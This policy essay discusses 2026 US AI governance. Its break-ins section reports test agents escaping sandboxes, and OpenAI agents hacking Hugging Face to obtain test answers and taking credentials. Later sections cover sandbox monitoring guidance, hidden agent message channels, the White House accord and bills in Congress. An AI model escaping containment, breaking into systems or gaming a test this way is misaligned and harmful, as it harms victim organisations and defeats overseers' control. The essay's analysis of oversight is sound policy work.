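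CAISI also continued testing, and its researchers examined the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 in June. CAISI does not buy weapons, which probably made it easier for both sides to keep its work separate from the dispute. But the NNSA sent Anthropic stop-work orders after the president's announcement, so a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons could also interrupt work on nuclear risk. It is unclear whether the orders affected the nuclear filter.

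Anthropic may have kept cooperating because it cared about the risks, wanted to repair the relationship, or hoped to look reasonable in court. Its conduct at least shows that a developer can give a government early access without being on good terms with it.

Other developers were more accommodating about military use. OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the break. Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI and xAI had accepted the department's demands. In a memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". The seven companies that signed in the spring presumably accepted the "any lawful use" clause too, since Hegseth had made it compulsory. Some OpenAI and Google employees supported Anthropic in court in a personal capacity.

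In the earlier inequality for the shadow of hierarchy, the chance of government action was higher with restraint (*q*) than without it (*p*), because the government penalised the restraint. The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could make this a lasting problem, because every developer trains its models to refuse some requests. A developer can still keep these safeguards on its public models, and the Pentagon must still show that excluding a supplier is reasonable. But a company that wants defence contracts now has a reason to agree in advance to set fewer limits.

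A statute on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance would deal with the original disagreement better than any company's terms of service. It would bind every supplier equally, so none could win a contract by dropping its limits, and it would meet the Pentagon's objection that private executives should not decide these matters. The conflict between buying AI models and judging them needs a separate remedy. An official outside the Pentagon could use the NSA's tests to decide which models are covered, and the government could promise in its testing agreements that contract disputes will not affect them.

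## The agent break-ins of 2026 and the White House accord

Developers usually test a model's hacking skills inside a sandbox, an isolated group of computers with little or no internet access. In the summer of 2026, agents escaped from several sandboxes and broke into the systems of real organisations. In *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, Johnson (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta among the companies that reported such escapes. Congress had passed no law specifically for such incidents, so victims and officials depended largely on what the developers noticed and chose to tell them.

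### Hugging Face

Over the weekend of 11 July an intruder moved through several internal systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, before the company's monitoring detected it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous agent had carried out the whole operation. The company had found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and login credentials and informed law enforcement, but did not know whose model was responsible.

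The agents belonged to OpenAI, which explained on 21 July that it had been testing its models' hacking skills with the usual filters off (OpenAI, 2026). The agents found a way onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype that OpenAI had never intended to release.

OpenAI took some time to connect its own investigation with the news. According to the programmer Simon Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the company contacted Hugging Face after the disclosure to ask about the effects, apparently without suspecting its own models. On 20 July it asked for help cancelling some Hugging Face credentials that its investigators had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating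 the same incident. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, OpenAI's confirmation came roughly ten days after the intrusion.

A spokesperson said the company also told law enforcement and other government authorities, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*. An unnamed source in the article said the company had been in contact with the US government since it learned of the breach.

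OpenAI had missed an earlier chance to stop the agents. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that models under test had reached the open internet by 26 May, 46 days before the attack, and that an internal team noticed. OpenAI conceded in August that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

A legal duty to report break-ins would have saved little time in July, because OpenAI publicly disclosed what had happened about a day after understanding it. The duty could have mattered much more in May, but only if it covered an agent that reached the internet without permission and had not yet harmed anyone.

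Hugging Face also encountered the dual-use problem as the victim of an attack. Its staff first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions with commercial frontier models, but the safeguards blocked their requests, which necessarily contained real attack commands. They then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and finished in hours a job that would usually have taken days. Hugging Face added that it was not arguing against safeguards on commercial models. OpenAI later admitted the company to its programme for trusted defenders, but a defender needs that status before an attack starts. Developers could reasonably offer advance vetting to any organisation that many others depend on.

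### The other break-ins

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. The public may have learned of the earliest breach more than three months after it happened. Anthropic had reported four cases by the end of September, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). In another case, an agent entered a Medicare portal in June, and Australia also waited about three months, until September, for the report.

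UK AISI, the government body that checks developers' models, also acknowledged 19 unsanctioned actions in its own test runs. Evidently, an official tester can lose control of an agent even without a commercial reason to hurry.

These cases include only break-ins that somebody noticed and made public, so they are not a fair sample. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI searched its records and found a few more accounts on other services that its models had entered with exposed credentials, though none of these intrusions was as severe. Johnson reports that many researchers at the developers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer. This is a guess, but companies that missed earlier escapes cannot easily rule it out.

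### Too early for a release review

The Hugging Face attack came two days after the public release of GPT-5.6, which officials and OpenAI had spent weeks reviewing. OpenAI was also running the same model in its laboratory without the public version's filters, and no release decision governed what the model could reach from there.

The prototype was even further from outside review. The June order's access window opens 30 days before a developer shares a model with trusted partners, and OpenAI planned no date for sharing the prototype. CAISI's agreements and UK AISI's pre-deployment tests also focus on models that a company plans to release. A developer can keep a stronger model for its own research for months without starting any of these procedures.

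More pre-release testing could add to the danger. Such tests often run with a model's filters off, as OpenAI's did, so testing every new model would mean more agents trying to hack systems without safeguards. Any rule that requires testing also needs to specify how testers isolate the agents in a sandbox, who watches them, and when someone must stop the run.

### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the parent of xAI. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

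According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, each company promised to monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, particularly in hacking, biology and chemistry, and to make sure that the models do not enter technical systems in unintended ways. Each also promised to assign an internal team to check that these controls work, engage an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

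The accord addresses the summer's events better than the June framework does, because its terms on training and unintended access apply to a model whether or not anyone plans to release it. Its promises are otherwise loose. The accord names no common auditor or test method, and the companies will meet regularly to work out standards among themselves. Each company's auditor reports to that company's board, so the government and the public may learn only what the company passes on.

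Companies choose and pay their financial auditors too, but those auditors follow standards the company did not write, and investors can sue over false accounts. The accord has no comparable safeguards and no legal force. A board committee could still do some good, because directors who have read in an auditor's report that agents are reaching the internet cannot easily claim later that they did not know.

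On 3 December members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories to agree on deadlines, CNA reports. The companies promised to form their internal teams, hire their auditors and announce their plans for putting the controls in place, all by 31 December 2026. They also promised to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and said they would "aim" for a board committee to meet by then.

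The auditors would start work 93 days after the signing, up to a month before the minimum standards were due. Early auditors may help write better standards, but they will have little to measure a company against until the standards are ready. In early December nobody yet knew whether the accord had changed what happens in a developer's sandbox.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. According to Geller, it will coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, critical infrastructure operators and civil society groups. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) also lists consumers and religious organisations among those the Force will consult. The announcement set no duties for developers and gave the Force no stated power to inspect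 them.

Clayton's position gives him access to what the intelligence agencies know about foreign hackers, which could help him judge how urgent a problem is. It also means that the official who oversees American spying coordinates AI security. This is more awkward because CISA is not part of the project. A hospital or water company would normally turn to CISA for help after a break-in, and may be slower to confide in an intelligence chief.

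The Force had done little publicly by December. On 5 November, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the Justice Department created its own task force to work with Clayton. That task force is meant to protect American AI from foreign states, international criminal groups and fraudsters, a list that does not include developers whose agents escape by accident. The December meeting on the accord's deadlines was more relevant to the break-ins, but it set dates for the companies without any announced government checks.

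### The October guidance

On 16 October, CISA, the NSA and CAISI published ten practices that cover the sandbox in more detail. Johnson calls the document the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing test environments. It advises developers to add technical controls to each layer of the system around a model, and to use separate monitoring tools that detect when the model tries to access something it should not have. It also advises staff to search their own networks for hidden channels that agents might use to leave each other messages. Under the guidance, executives should decide whether to pause or restart a project, and only after hearing about the risks.

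The agencies warn developers not to rely only on AI systems to watch other AI systems. Chris Painter, president of the research organisation METR, told Congress that month that frontier companies rely almost entirely on such monitoring because the agents generate far more records than people can read. The agencies are probably right to want a human in the process. Given the volume of records, a workable compromise is to let software sort them and require a person to review any sign that an agent has left its sandbox. OpenAI's experience in May suggests that the person also needs the authority to stop the test.

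The agencies do not check whether anyone follows the advice. Like the accord, they recommend independent outside auditors, and the choice of auditor is already controversial. Critics say OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on small non-profits such as METR and Redwood Research when they could hire established security firms. The complaint is only partly fair to OpenAI, which brought in CrowdStrike, a large security company, as well as METR and Redwood to examine the Hugging Face incident. Investigating a runaway agent requires both CrowdStrike's expertise in reconstructing intrusions and METR's in explaining why a model behaved as it did. The more serious weakness is that OpenAI can choose its own investigators and agree terms with them.

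### The case for binding rules

A simple model shows why voluntary disclosure works better in some cases than in others. Suppose a developer has discovered that its agent broke into someone else's system. Let *D* be what disclosure would cost it, *t* the chance that someone else traces the break-in to the company if it stays silent, and *S* the extra damage to its reputation if it then appears to have hidden the facts. Silence has an expected cost of *t* × (*D* + *S*), so on these terms alone disclosure pays if

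*t* > *D* / (*D* + *S*).

If *S* is three times *D*, the developer should disclose whenever the chance of exposure exceeds 25%. Hugging Face had already published its findings and hired forensic specialists, so OpenAI had good reason to expect exposure. A small business with poor records, by contrast, might never trace an intruder. A legal duty to report adds a fine, *F*, for developers who are caught, which lowers the threshold to *D* / (*D* + *S* + *F*). If *F* is six times *D*, the threshold drops to 10%.

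These numbers are invented, and the model leaves out conscience, which may have influenced the companies. It also leaves out the possibility that a developer doesn't notice a break-in. A fine for not reporting does nothing in that case, and it could make a company reluctant to look for break-ins. A reporting law therefore works best with a requirement to monitor tests and keep records that an outsider can examine.

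Some of the pressure for binding rules came from the developers. OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation on 9 September. Anthropic went further and sent members of Congress a draft bill. Both companies already spend heavily on safeguards and testing, so they have a commercial reason to want rules that make their rivals do the same, but their proposals may still be good policy.

On 7 October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles for a law that include a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Her framework would also require developers to report promptly when they lose control of an agent or a critical safeguard fails, which would probably have required OpenAI to report in May.

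Binding rules already exist elsewhere. Illinois has passed a law requiring audits, which are only voluntary under the accord. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information about these models and access to them, order their restriction or withdrawal, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

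The European law carries large fines, but it has gaps in the same places as the voluntary American arrangements. It excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does little to govern how an intelligence service uses a hacking model. It also largely exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so it would mostly not have covered OpenAI's prototype. It probably would have covered GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

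### Bills before Congress

In September, senators were discussing a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Deccan Chronicle's *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could have asked developers to prove they were taking such steps. The draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Meanwhile, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

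The American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced in the House on 10 November, is the bill that would most directly make the June framework compulsory. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, it would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before release, along with records of their training and safety tests. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A developer could generally deploy the model only after acting on the agency's recommendations, unless the government missed its deadline.

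That last provision protects companies if the regulator's review is slow. The June order needed no such protection because no company had to wait. Gottheimer argues that private testers can't replace that kind of review because they lack the security clearances. The same objection applies to the accord, since its auditors may be unable to see the NSA's classified benchmark.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in June by the Republican Jay Obernolte, would regulate more of a developer's operations. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that the bill has 11 co-sponsors from both parties and would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. Anthropic's draft, summarised in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), would place similar duties on the largest developers and require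 registered outside evaluators to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. The most drastic proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, would pause development of systems trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. That is a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's order.

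| Proposal | Who could stop a model, and when | Would it reach a model that stays in the laboratory? |
|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | The NSA, in effect, if the developer does not act on its recommendations | Apparently not, because the review precedes release |
| FRONTIER Act | The commerce secretary, if there is an imminent catastrophic risk | Yes, it covers development and internal use |
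| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request, if very great harm is likely soon | Partly, since it covers use as well as release |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Nobody need decide, because the pause is automatic until a new department has staff and rules | Yes, it stops training |

The FRONTIER Act fits the summer's break-ins best. Its emergency power would probably not have applied to the Hugging Face attack, which was serious but far from catastrophic. But under its reporting and audit duties, someone outside OpenAI might have learned of May's warning signs.

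Anthropic's draft sets a precise and very high threshold for blocking a model: a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. None of the reported break-ins came close to that. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would need a court's approval first. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that rule after the June export-control letter, though requiring a judge's approval would also address the main legal complaint about the letter. The draft would override some state laws on outside evaluation, possibly including Illinois's.

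Other bills would rely more on victims to act. The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy, would let people sue over hacking by AI agents. Lawsuits could compensate a company like Hugging Face, though they would help less if the victim never learned who broke in. The prospect of paying damages would also give developers a reason to spend more on their sandboxes.

None of these bills had become law by early December. Democrats had won both houses of Congress in November. Crowell & Moring expected them to press for rules on frontier models but thought divided government made the scope and timing uncertain. Any bill not passed before the new Congress met in January would lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

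### The administration's objections

The administration says it prefers voluntary measures mainly because it wants to protect American innovation and because it regards mandatory licensing as part of the overly burdensome regulation that the June order rejects. Opponents of stricter controls add that slowing American developers could help foreign competitors. These are reasonable objections to a rule that delays a release, since even a month uses up part of the developers' short lead over open-weight models.

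They are much weaker against a duty to report a break-in. A developer can notify the government and the victim within three days while it keeps building its next model, and the accord's signatories have already agreed to do most of the monitoring such a report would need. Containment rules would slow developers more. OpenAI said in July that its new infrastructure controls were slowing its research. It accepted the slowdown after the attack, but a competitor that has had no public incident may not, and under the voluntary guidance its only reason to do so is the fear of an incident like the Hugging Face one.
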